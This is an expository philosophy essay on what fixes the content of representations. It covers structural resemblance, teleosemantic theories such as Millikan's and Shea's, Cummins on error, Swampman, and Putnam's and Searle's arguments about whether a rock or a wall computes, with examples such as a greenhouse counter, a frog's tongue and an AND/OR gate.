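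Newman had considered a similar reply, that only "real" relations count, not "fictitious" ones. He thought anyone who gave it would have to sort relations into important and trivial ones, which is much harder to defend.

The proposal does make a match in structure nontrivial. It also suits opponents of the claim about content, because whether a relation is natural doesn't depend on who reads the map. But it is hard to say how natural a relation must be. If only the relations of fundamental physics qualify, "is two streets north of" probably doesn't, and the map of Chicago represents nothing that people want from a map. If we relax the standard enough to admit streets, we need some reason to still exclude glinking.

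A more serious problem is that one structure can match many things under natural relations. The three lines match the people's heights and ages, and the weights of any three stones. A plan of four streets crossing four others matches neighbourhoods in a great many cities. Cummins would accept that it represents them all. If the plan represents only one of them, natural relations are not enough to determine which.

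A commenter on a related post, *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013), recommends starting with what people do when they model something. A modeller works under a description that already limits which objects and relations are of interest, so Newman's objection doesn't arise. The commenter admits that this gives up on realism from the start, since the description is often a convention or even a fiction. This approach also reintroduces Minsky's observer, whose questions are already about something.

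### Keeping only relations that operations respond to

The alternative is to let the system's own operations determine which relations matter. Shea, for example, counts a structural correspondence only if the system exploits it to carry out its tasks. Markman and Dietrich similarly base the core idea of representation on what they call mediating states, which are internal states carrying information that a system uses to further its goals.

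There is some evidence that a match in structure can mislead if we ignore what the system does with it. Sun scored operations on a network's activity by how closely they agreed geometrically with a true change of hue. A random operation could score higher than a properly fitted one and still completely ruin the behaviour of the later stages.

How much this remedy achieves depends on which operations we include. Piantadosi describes a learner who sees that summer follows spring, autumn follows summer, and so on, and who needs internal symbols that obey the same relations. A greenhouse controller could do this with a two-digit counter to which it adds 1 every three months, dropping any carry:

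00 → 01 → 10 → 11 → 00

There are 24 ways to pair the four codes with the four seasons. Adding 1 satisfies Newell's law under only four of them, those that keep the seasons in order. The law therefore narrows the choice but doesn't settle whether 11 stands for winter or summer. The counter would also satisfy the law for a weathervane that makes quarter turns, with the codes standing for north, east, south and west. Piantadosi says that the structure of facts about seasons is, by itself, no different from the structure of facts about who is whose father.

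But adding 1 is an operation on codes only. It selects a relation among the codes, much as comparing lengths selected a relation among Palmer's lines, while Newman's freedom to choose a relation in the world remains. To restrict that choice, we have to include the operations that connect the counter with its surroundings. Suppose a light sensor sets the counter to 11 when the shortest days of the year begin, and the controller runs the heating at 11 and opens the roof at 01. Then 11 goes with winter and 01 with summer, and the codes can no longer be paired with the weathervane. The sensor does the encoding and the heater and roof do something like the decoding, so an onlooker can't freely choose either pairing.

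Newell took a similar view of computers. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) explain that a symbol in a computer's memory gives access to other structures in the memory. They hold that representing the external world is a function of the computational system as a whole.

The second remedy does more than the first to explain why a structure that matches many things is about one of them. It still partly depends on the first, because the sensor and heater count as responding to light and cold only if we are allowed to describe the greenhouse in those terms and not by some relation like glinking. It also doesn't select a single content. In an ordinary year, 11 could mean that it is winter, that the days are short or that the plants need heat, and nothing the controller does distinguishes between these.

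It also makes mistakes hard to explain. If a faulty sensor sets the counter to 11 in July, the heating will come on. We would like to say that the controller misrepresents the season as winter. But if 11 stands for whatever the controller's operations now connect it with, it stands for summer, and the controller has made no mistake about the season.

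## If use fixes content, how can a representation be wrong or unused?

The greenhouse with the faulty sensor is a problem for anyone who thinks that a state represents whatever now goes with it. The simplest theory of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory, defines content by causes alone and ignores use. On this theory, a state represents that a cat is present if and only if the presence of a cat always causes it. Now suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. A fox has caused the state, so the state can't represent only cats. At best it represents "a cat or a small fox". But there is a small fox, so Joan was right. The theory can't allow for mistakes, because whatever causes the state by mistake becomes part of its content. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

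Measuring information doesn't solve the problem, because a consistent error, like the swapped blood types, loses no information. In an example from Baker and colleagues, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for things on the right. To call that person's visual states wrong, we need a standard for how they ought to match the world. The best-developed proposal takes that standard from use, though not from whatever users happen to do.

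### What the consumer needs

In Ruth Millikan's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, every representation stands between a producer that makes it and one or more consumers that respond to it. Natural selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, for example, and the beavers that hear it dive. To find out what a splash represents, we go through three steps:

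1. Find out what the consumers' response is for. Diving is for escaping danger.
2. Look at the past occasions when the response achieved this and so helped beavers that respond in this way to survive and breed.
3. Ask which match between splashes and the world explains the success on those occasions.

A beaver's splash matches the world when there is danger at the place and time of the splash. Diving in response saved lives when the match held and wasted energy when it didn't. So a splash represents danger here and now. Millikan calls the way things worked on the successful occasions "Normal", with a capital N, and it need not be usual. Even if most splashes were false alarms, the successful dives could be what kept the habit going. If a nervous beaver splashes at a falling branch, the splash is false. It doesn't come to mean "danger or a falling branch", because diving away from branches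 never did beavers any good.

The same steps work for richer systems. In the honeybee's dance, the length and direction of one part vary, and the followers' flight varies with them. One rule pairs every possible dance with a distance and direction to nectar, including dances that no bee has performed.

Millikan's theory provides the strongest case for the claim that use fixes content. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), describes monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, but not because of how they sound. If the monkeys had evolved to make the first call when they saw eagles, and to look up when they heard it, the same noise in the same forest would have been about eagles. Millikan's theory also deals with Newman's objection that anything matches anything under some relation,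 because the only match that counts is the one on which the consumers' success has depended.

In the greenhouse, the designer's purpose plays the role that natural selection plays in Millikan's theory. The heating is meant to get the plants through the cold months, so 11 stands for winter even when a fault produces it in July, and the controller then misrepresents the season. But a designer's purposes are already about something, so a theory of minds can't start with them. Millikan starts with natural selection, which has no purposes in that sense.

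### The frog that snaps at specks

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is often a fly but could be a drifting seed. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that controls the tongue uses it. What does the signal represent?

For Millikan, the frog's signal represents frog food. The tongue mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it did only when the signal coincided with something nutritious.

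On Karen Neander's theory, a signal's content depends on what the system producing it was selected to respond to. Natural selection favoured frogs whose eyes and brains responded to small, dark, moving things. It can't have favoured a response to nutritional value, since no frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to that. The signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving. The light that reaches the eye also causes the signal, but Neander excludes it from the content because responding to the light was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

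| Theory | What fixes the content | Content of the signal | Frog snaps at a seed | Brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal | Whatever causes the signal | A fly, a seed, a hand or anything else that sets it off | Correct | Correct |
| Neander's | What the visual system evolved to respond to | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Mistaken |
| Millikan's | What the tongue mechanism needs in order to feed the frog | Frog food | Mistaken | Mistaken |

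(Frogs with damage to a region called the thalamus do try to catch experimenters' hands, and even their own legs.)

Some philosophers think we should use scientists' explanations to choose between the last two rows. In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Schulte proposed testing a theory of content by whether it fits our best explanations of animal behaviour, and argued that Millikan's fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difficulty is that in mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents an object's surface features first and only then the deeper properties that matter for survival. In Millikan's theory, the frog represents the deeper property and no surface features.

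Paul Pietroski raised the same sort of problem with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an internal state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach, and a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one. Millikan accepts that her theory gives the state this content. She asks how else a tortoise could think there was food in a certain direction, since nobody can see nutritional value.

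Millikan's contents may also be too specific. A diseased fly doesn't help a frog, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is nearby, so the signal might seem to represent uninfected food with no crow about. Millikan replies that it could do so only if the visual system were sensitive to something that carried this information, and nothing that does reaches the frog's eye. This reply is sensible, but it makes content depend partly on the producer. In her later work Millikan stresses producers more and rejects the label "consumer theory". The frog example suggests that a theory of content needs both producers and consumers, which Marr's definition left open.

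Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think the frog's signal has no precise content. That is plausible for a signal that does nothing except release the tongue. But if they are right, there may be no fact about whether a frog that snaps at a seed has made a mistake.

### Correspondences that a system exploits

Shea keeps Millikan's idea that content depends on past success but drops the division into producers and consumers, which is hard to apply to a brain whose parts are all connected. He starts from the idea that representations should explain how a system manages to do certain things.

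These things are its task functions. An outcome is a task function only if the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light barely meets this condition, and one that responds only to temperature doesn't meet it. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection or learning from feedback, have helped the individual itself to survive, or have been intended by a designer.

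The system must also achieve the outcome through internal states that stand in useful relations to the world. These relations can be correlations or structural correspondences, and only those that directly explain how the system performs its task functions fix content. For example, the greenhouse code 11 correlates with both short days and cold weather. Turning on the heating when the code is 11 keeps the plants alive because the weather is cold. The short days help to explain this only through their connection with the cold, so 11 represents the cold season. Nothing the controller did in the previous section could separate these two contents, but Shea's requirement does so by appealing to what explains the controller's success.

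His main example of a structural correspondence is the map in a rat's hippocampus, where some cells fire when the rat is in particular places. In a much simplified version, cells N, A, B, C and F correspond to the nest, three landmarks and a food source. Cells are linked whenever a path directly joins their places, so that activity in one tends to activate the other. The links are N–A, A–F, N–B, B–C and C–F. Before the rat leaves the nest, activity spreads from N one link at a time, reaching F in two steps through A and in three through B and C. The rat therefore sets off towards A and reaches the food by the shorter route.

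The links match the paths, but they also match the friendships among any five people who know one another in the same pattern. The cells also have other relations, such as their distances from one another in the brain tissue. Exploitation narrows down both which relation does the representing and what it represents. The spread of activity depends on the links and not on the distances, so the links do the representing. Among the many things the links match, only the paths explain why the rat finds food, so the links represent the paths. If a fallen tree now blocks the path from A, the links stay the same and the rat's map is wrong.

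Shea's theory resembles Millikan's closely enough that it may also assign contents that are too specific. A rat succeeds only if its path is free of cats, so the theory could imply that the rat represents the path as free of cats. But the theory clearly separates the roles of structure and use. A match in structure explains the rat's success, and the rat's operations and needs determine which match is relevant.

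### The map of the wrong city

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, starts with error and draws conclusions about content from it. In one of his examples, a chess program evaluating a series of moves needs to represent the position they would lead to. It mistakenly represents a different position, which is a stalemate, and so rejects a good move. The representation itself isn't defective, since it would be correct in another game where that position was on the board. The error is that its content, the stalemate, doesn't match its target, the position that this step of the program is supposed to represent.

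Error in this sense is different from falsehood. If someone is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Paris is the capital of France", they have made an error even though their statement is true.

Suppose a driver in Boston uses a map of Chicago. The target is Boston and the content is Chicago, and this mismatch explains why she reaches a dead end where the map shows a bridge. But if a map represents whatever its user uses it to represent, her map represents Boston, because she is using it for Boston. Content and target are then the same, so we can no longer explain why she reached the dead end by saying that the map was wrong.

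In *More about Error*, from the same book, Cummins argues that a use theorist is not entitled to reply that the driver is obviously misusing the map. If a chess program concedes a draw in a game it could have won, we can say that it misrepresented the position, but we can equally say that it was playing another game, "schess", in which the move was excellent. If the program's behaviour is all that fixes what its states represent, any evidence of an error is better evidence that we have misinterpreted the states. Content would also explain nothing, because the map's meaning would only be a summary of the turns it leads the driver to make. Saying that she turned left because of what the map meant to her would be like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to put people to sleep.

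This argument seems conclusive against the view that actual use fixes content. Defenders of use answer that *proper* use fixes it. The publisher made the map to guide people around Chicago, and map readers' habits are suited to maps made in that way. So its content is Chicago, whatever this driver does with it. What she is doing today makes Boston the target, so the content and the target still don't match. Millikan thinks that much of Cummins's theory restates her own, since both use a mechanism's function to fix what it ought to represent.

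Cummins had anticipated this answer, and his first complaint is that being correct is different from being useful. If the driver in Boston used her Chicago map to look for Lake Michigan, she would drive east and reach the harbour, so the map would help her find water even though it was wrong.

A visual system that is often wrong can be more useful than a more accurate one. Cummins gives the example of a field mouse (the numbers here are invented). Suppose 100 birds pass over the mouse, 95 crows and 5 hawks. Running for cover uses 1 unit of energy, and failing to run from a hawk is as bad as losing 1,000. A fast visual system that treats every bird as a hawk uses 100 units. A slower one that never mistakes a crow for a hawk, but takes too long over one hawk in five, loses the equivalent of 4 + 1,000 = 1,004. Evolution favours the fast system, despite its errors. Cummins concludes that the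 uses that helped the mechanism to spread include many wrong ones, so we can't define correct uses as the ones that helped.

Millikan has a good reply. She asks what explains the benefit, and running away from crows brought none. The fast system spread because of the five hawks, so its signal represents a hawk and is false 95 times out of 100, which is what Cummins wanted to say.

His trout is a harder case. Light bends as it enters water, so an insect 12 cm above the surface looks about 16 cm up to a fish straight below it. Imagine a trout whose jumping mechanism corrects for this by aiming at three quarters of the height it receives from the eyes. If we gave this trout better eyes that delivered the true height of 12 cm, it would aim at 9 cm and miss. Cummins would call the new visual state accurate but useless, but Millikan would say it is inaccurate, because in a trout that reads heights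 this way, the state we call "12" represents a height of 9 cm. They disagree about whether what the state represents depends on how the trout is built to read it. The byte 10000010 suggests that Millikan is right, because nobody would say that it accurately represents 130 in a machine built to read it as −126.

Millikan asks Cummins what determines which position a chess program's data structure represents, if not how the program is built to read it. She also finds it peculiar that, on Cummins's theory, a representation can be correct even when the system cannot use it without breaking down, as might happen with an upside-down map.

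Cummins's second complaint, like the earlier objection from the unread map, is about the order of explanation. If we define a correct map as one that brings success, we can't then explain success by the map's correctness. Shea's theory largely avoids this problem. The match between links and paths explains the rat's success but doesn't depend on it. Past success only determines which of the rat's many matches are contents.

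Cummins's best point concerns forced errors, which a system can't avoid because it has no way of representing the truth. Suppose a navigation device can only draw streets that meet at right angles. Every map it makes of Boston will be wrong. Proper use can account for this error, because the device's success in places like Chicago fixes what its lines mean. But some schemes may never have been exactly right about anything. If Kant was right that human vision always presents space as Euclidean, then vision is always slightly wrong, because physical space isn't Euclidean. Our ancestors did well because their vision was *nearly* right. A use theorist has to explain why the content of vision is exact Euclidean geometry, which was never true, rather than something vaguer that was always true. Neither Millikan's three steps nor Shea's requirement gives an obvious answer.

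### Maps and memories that nobody uses

Use theorists can appeal to proper use to explain the surveyor's map of Chicago, which has been locked in a safe since the day he drew it. He followed the usual rules for street maps, which people know how to read, so the map represents Chicago even if nobody ever opens the safe. Similarly, a heart valve in a jar is still for controlling the flow of blood. The cracked mud that happens to match the streets has no such history, so it represents nothing.

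Cummins counts both the map and the mud as representing Chicago. But as Millikan explains Cummins's view, a structure is *about* something only when a system applies it to a target. The surveyor applied his map to Chicago when he drew it. Nobody has applied the mud to anything, so even on Cummins's view it isn't about Chicago.

A memory that someone never retrieves is similar. If you notice where a neighbour hides a spare key and never think of it again, your memory still came from a system for storing facts in a form you could recall later. It has its content whether or not you recall it, just as a bee's dance has its content whether or not another bee watches.

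Content that a system has but can't yet use is a problem for use theories. In *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), Cummins and colleagues call this unexploited content and argue that theories like Millikan's can't allow for it. Suppose a child learns the way to school and at first can only follow the route turn by turn. Years later she uses the same memory to work out a short cut across a field. It seems natural to say that her memory already represented the distances and angles, and she has only now learned to use them. But if content depends on what her mind was fitted to do with the memory, it seems that the memory didn't represent them until she learned to use them.

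*More about Error* discusses Galileo's diagrams, in which one side stands for time, another for speed, and the area for the distance travelled. If a body speeds up steadily from rest to 6 metres per second in 4 seconds, the diagram is a right-angled triangle with an area of ½ × 4 × 6 = 12, so the body travels 12 metres. If the body speeds up unsteadily, the sloping side becomes a curve. The area still represents the distance, but Cummins says that the ruler-and-compass geometry of the time could not be used to compare that area with others.

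Use theorists can explain Galileo's curves. His rule that area stands for distance covers every figure of that kind, and people had used it successfully on triangles, just as the rule for bees' dances covers dances that no bee has performed. The child's case is different because she wasn't using distances at all. A use theorist could say that her memory carried information about distances without representing them. This is consistent, but it implies that the memory gained content on the day she found the short cut, although nothing in it had changed. Simon's definition of form had the same odd consequence for a diagram when its reader learned geometry.

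### Swampman's first day

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets Davidson's friends, and nobody notices a difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so no part of him has been selected for anything. On Millikan's theory, his brain therefore has no functions and nothing in it represents anything. Even his apparent memory of the way home isn't about a house and is neither true nor false, which many people find absurd.

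The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Millikan and Neander say the intuition is mistaken. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water was impossible, because water is H₂O. Similarly, having content may consist in having a certain history, even if we can easily imagine one without the other. Papineau says the intuition is irrelevant, since his theory is about what representations are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Others give up the appeal to history. For Bence Nanay, a part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, and this can be true of Swampman's parts as soon as he exists.

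Shea's account of content requires less history than Millikan's. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that on Shea's view Swampman begins without settled contents but can acquire them by interacting with the world and learning from the results. They add that the same reasoning matters for large language models, which were trained but did not evolve biologically.

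Shea's answer still doesn't account for the first day. Swampman reaches the house that morning because the pattern in his head matches the streets, and he reaches it the following week for the same reason. It is strange to say that content explains only the second walk when the match explains both. This is better support for Cummins's complaint about the order of explanation than the bare intuition that Swampman must have thoughts.

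The Swampman case only partly supports Cummins. His theory allows that Swampman's brain could contain a structure that matches the streets, but error also requires a target, and targets depend on what a mechanism is for. Millikan reads Cummins as explaining what a mechanism is for by something like a history of selection. If that is right, Swampman's representations have contents but no targets, so Cummins's theory doesn't count his wrong turning as an error either.

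### A job that only a representation could do

These theories try to say what a state represents, while William Ramsey asks whether we had any reason to call it a representation at all. In *Demands on a representational theory* (2007), he asks readers to imagine an explanation of some mental ability that doesn't mention representations. It would presumably describe a mechanism with internal states that respond to certain inputs. But many researchers would say that those states represent the inputs, and that the mechanism as a whole implicitly represents how to do the task. On this broad view, it is nearly impossible to conceive of a mechanism without representations, and calling a state a representation means only that it is inside the system and has effects.

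Ramsey therefore requires that a structure's being a representation add something distinctive to the explanation of how the system operates. He thinks that most theories on which the mind manipulates symbols, as a conventional computer program does, meet this requirement, but that most newer theories, including many in neuroscience and neural network research, don't. He compares their talk of representations to the solid spheres that Copernicus kept in his astronomy. The spheres had once explained why the stars stayed in formation as they circled the Earth, but in the new system the Earth turned, so the spheres were no longer needed to explain this. Ramsey concludes only that the newer theories misdescribe some of their own parts, not that they are false.

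The crude causal theory fails by this standard, since it counts every reliable effect as a representation. Cummins's chess program passes easily, because it tries out moves on a stand-in for the board before making one. The rat also passes, because it compares two routes before leaving the nest. Shea's theory explains both cases well, but critics such as Michael Rescorla think its requirements are too weak, because systems that don't represent anything can meet them.

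The frog's signal does not seem to qualify as a representation, because it connects the eye to the tongue and we can describe what it does as we would describe a switch. On Millikan's account, the signal's history determines what the switch is for and when it has gone off at the wrong time, but Ramsey could reply that a smoke alarm's wiring also has a purpose and can also go wrong. The greenhouse example suggests that a simple mechanism might be enough for representation. If the gardener wired the heater straight to the light sensor, the current in the wire would be just another link in a chain of causes. The counter, however, keeps track of the season between one winter and the next by adding 1 every three months, and the controller can read it when there is nothing outside for the sensor to detect.

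## Does the user have to be someone outside the system?

In winter, the greenhouse controller reads its counter and turns on the heating. If reading the code 11 meant understanding that it is winter, the controller would need an inner state with that meaning, and something inside it would have to read that state too. Each reader would contain another, like the nested Russian dolls to which Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* compares the regress. (Philosophers call the imagined inner reader a homunculus, Latin for "little man".)

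In his lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle raised this worry about the descriptions that the visual system constructs in Marr's theory. He asked, "Who is reading the description?" It is unclear why we should call it a description if nobody reads it, but if somebody does, we have explained how people see by supposing that someone inside them sees.

### Readers that understand nothing

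The usual reply is that a user inside a system only has to respond to a structure, as a bee responds to a dance by flying off in the right direction. Daniel Dennett argued that we can replace a clever inner reader with a team of stupider ones, replace each of those with a team of stupider ones still, and go on until the jobs are so simple that a switch can do them. Searle illustrates the idea with a computer that multiplies six by eight:

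- At the top, one homunculus knows how to multiply.
- Below it are homunculi that can't multiply but can add. They add six to itself seven times.
- Below them are some that can't add but can turn decimal numerals into binary, so that 6 becomes 110.
- Further down are some that know only how to operate on binary symbols.
- At the bottom, each homunculus can only print or erase a digit.

Together the bottom ones produce 110000, which is binary for 48, although none of them knows what multiplication is.

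Searle objected that a switch at the bottom only changes a voltage, perhaps from 4 volts to 7, and that 7 volts is a 1 only if someone counts it as a 1. A computer's owner can do that, but a brain has no owner outside it. Searle concluded that the visual system doesn't really compute anything. We can describe it as computing, but we can also describe a nail as computing how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood.

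Searle's objection is different from the regress. Dennett's teams show that nobody inside the machine needs to understand arithmetic, but Searle was asking what makes the voltages symbols at all. If an observer decides that, and can decide freely, then a rock's states should serve as symbols just as well as a chip's voltages.

### A rock that runs a program

Hilary Putnam argued for something very close to that in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). The argument, which Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through in detail, is about finite-state automata. These are machines that we can describe completely by listing their states and the rules for moving between them. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and always moves from one to the other. To show that a rock implements this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07, we take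 four steps:

1. Divide the time into seven minutes.
2. Let s₁ be the collection of all the exact physical conditions the rock is in during the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second, and so on up to s₇. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same condition twice, and the collections don't overlap.
3. Say that the rock is in state a whenever its condition belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever its condition belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆.
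4. Pair a with A and b with B.

The rock now goes through the same states as the automaton. If we group the collections differently, it goes through the states of a traffic light instead.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Putnam's automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
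| Traffic light | red | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

The method works for any automaton that takes no input. It defines the rock's states by copying the automaton's sequence, much as we defined glinking by copying the lines on a map.

Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as that program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that a brain runs.

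Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have thought that anything with the right functional organization has a mind. Oron Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that, on this view, Putnam's result would mean that the rock has a mind and that each human brain has infinitely many functional organizations at once, each of them a different mind.

Searle didn't rely heavily on the wall example. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the right causal relations between a program's states. His deeper point was that being a symbol isn't a physical property like mass. We might find a chair-shaped object in nature, but it functions as a chair only relative to someone who treats it as one, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it. Searle concluded that "The brain is a digital computer" has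 no clear meaning, and so isn't even false, until we know whose interpretation it refers to.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied that implementing an automaton takes more than going through the right sequence of states. If the rule is that B follows A, the system must be one that *would* go into the state paired with B whenever it was in the state paired with A, however it got there.

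The rock fails this test in two ways. If someone had kicked it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a condition outside all seven collections. Also, an automaton may have rules for states it never reaches on a particular run, such as "from C, go to D", and Putnam's method pairs nothing with those states. The rock at best copies one run, as a film of a chess game copies the players' moves but can't respond to a different opening.

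Chalmers then tried to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it and could be as simple as scratches on the rock. Suppose the automaton has four rules: from A go to B, from B go to A, from C go to D, and from D go to C. When the dial is at 1, we pair the clock's successive states with A, B, A, B and so on. When it is at 2, we pair them with C, D, C, D. The rock then satisfies all four rules, including the two that don't apply at the current dial setting. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each starting state leads to only one sequence of states.

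An automaton with inputs can branch, so its states are harder to pair with those of a physical system. But a system that records all its past inputs can still satisfy the rules for implementation too easily. Chalmers compared two devices that receive numbers. One outputs 0 every time, and the other works out whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first device, it satisfies the rules for implementing the second, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

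His solution was to require structure inside each state. In what he called a combinatorial state automaton, each state has several parts, and each part corresponds to a separate region of the physical system. The rules specify how each part changes depending on the others, and they must hold for every combination. An eight-bit adder, for example, must give the right result for all 65,536 pairs of bytes, not just for the pairs somebody enters.

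A system could still meet the requirement trivially if every part recorded the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, too long for any real object to hold. Chalmers thought even an imaginary object of that size shouldn't count, but he left open what further condition would exclude it.

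What a system would have done with other inputs clearly matters for representation, since a broken calculator that always displays 5 isn't adding when someone enters 2 + 3. Some philosophers doubt that such unused possibilities should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, on which any open physical system implements one run of an automaton over a limited time. This doubt has some force when applied to consciousness, because it is odd to think that someone's experience right now depends on what their brain would have done with a different input.

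By Chalmers's standard, Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't run Wordstar. Chalmers did accept that computation is relative to observers in a weak sense, because most systems implement several automata and we choose which to talk about. But whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter.

### AND, OR and a paper cutter

Chalmers's conditions concern causes and effects, so they exclude the rock but don't determine what the remaining systems represent. Suppose a device outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high.

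| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. In the last column, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both readings are correct for every input. *How to Compute Using Quantum Walks* (2020) points out that we can swap all the zeros and ones in an ordinary computer and get another valid encoding.

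Shagrir's version with three voltage ranges blocks the reply that the device has just one causal structure and we are only changing the labels. His device outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage in every other case. If we count low and middle as 0 and high as 1, it computes AND. If we count low as 0 and both middle and high as 1, it computes OR. The two readings differ in which voltages count as the same state, as well as in what we call them.

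The rest of the system can settle this disagreement. The device might, for example, be part of a paper cutter with two buttons, each of which sends a low voltage when up, a middle voltage when pressed halfway and a high voltage when pressed fully. If the output goes to a motor that starts only on a high voltage, the blade falls only when the operator presses both buttons fully. The motor stays off at both low and middle voltages, so for the motor the device computes AND. If the same output also goes to a warning light that comes on at a middle or high voltage, the light comes on when the operator presses either button, even halfway, so for the light the device computes OR. The device computes both at once for two different users inside the machine, and no outside observer has to choose between them.

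The motor doesn't determine whether high means 1 or 0. "The blade falls only if both buttons are down" and "the blade stays up if at least one button isn't down" are the same rule, stated with AND in the first case and OR in the second. The choice hardly matters here, because everyone can agree about the buttons and the blade without mentioning digits.

The choice seems to matter more with numbers. When an eight-digit adder receives 00000010 and 00000011, it outputs 00000101, so 2 + 3 = 5. If we swap every 0 and 1, the same voltages stand for 253, 252 and 250. The circuit now adds its two inputs plus 1, since 253 + 252 + 1 = 506, which wraps around to 506 − 256 = 250 in eight digits. Connecting the adder to more circuits of the same kind won't show which reading is right, because we can swap the digits in those circuits too.

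Suppose the adder receives its inputs from two coin slots and its output controls a tray that pays out coins. If someone puts two coins in one slot and three in the other, the machine returns five. We can still write the number of coins in the first slot as 253, but that is now just an unusual numeral for two. So the question does move outward, until it reaches things like coins and fingers. There it becomes the previous section's problem of how to determine which of the many things connected with a state the state is about.

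### Someone to encode and decode

*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) argues that a physical system computes only when something uses it to predict the result of an abstract calculation. In one example, someone uses a calculator to split a £50 restaurant bill between six friends. They turn the problem into 50 ÷ 6 and encode it by pressing keys, the electronics change state, and they decode the display as 8.33. The result must be close enough to the one they would have got by working it out.

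This is like Newell's representation law, but it also requires something that actually does the encoding and decoding, and a well-tested theory of the device, so that the user can rely on its answer before knowing the right one. Putnam's rock doesn't meet the second requirement, because we can't pair its states with the automaton's states A and B until we know what both the rock and the automaton did. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a similar point. By Putnam's logic, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on implements any program if we pair the first number with the program's first step and continue from there, but the pairing only lists steps we have already worked out.

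*Physical Computing* (2022) objects that an account built on mappings between physical and abstract states risks the same problem as Putnam's. Requiring prediction seems to answer this objection for rocks, but it doesn't settle whether the two-voltage device computes AND or OR, since a designer who decides in advance that high voltage means 0 can use the device to predict OR. Horsman and colleagues accept that different decodings can yield different computations even if nothing else about the system changes.

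They call whatever does the encoding and decoding a computational entity. It doesn't have to be human or conscious, and an artificial intelligence using a calculator would qualify. They also insist that whether one is present is a matter of fact. By watching a student closely, we can find out whether she is putting problems into a calculator and reading off answers. If a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation, the cat isn't solving one. The people who once worked in groups on long calculations, each repeating one small task, were part of the computer and not its users, because they had no access to the encoding or decoding.

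On this view, a hieroglyphic inscription communicated nothing during the centuries when nobody could read it. That is reasonable for communication, which needs a receiver, but less convincing for content. The scholars who deciphered the script discovered content that was already there, as it was in the hospital's encrypted record.

Horsman and colleagues leave philosophers to explain how anything physical comes to represent something abstract. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) models the representing entity as a second physical system beside the computer, which makes it easier to see how one part of a machine could be the user of another. But we still need to know what gives the entity's own states their content. Minsky left the same question open when he put an observer in his definition.

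### A gloss for the theorist

Egan distinguishes two kinds of content in *How to Think about Mental Content*. A mechanism's mathematical content is the numbers, or other mathematical objects, that its inputs and outputs stand for. Its cognitive content is what people usually have in mind when they talk about representation, such as an edge or the position of a cup.

One of her examples is Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the hand is at (10, 20) and the cup is at (40, 60), the difference is (30, 40), which is how far the hand has to move in each direction. A sailor could do the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure, so the mathematics doesn't determine whether it is about hands or ships.

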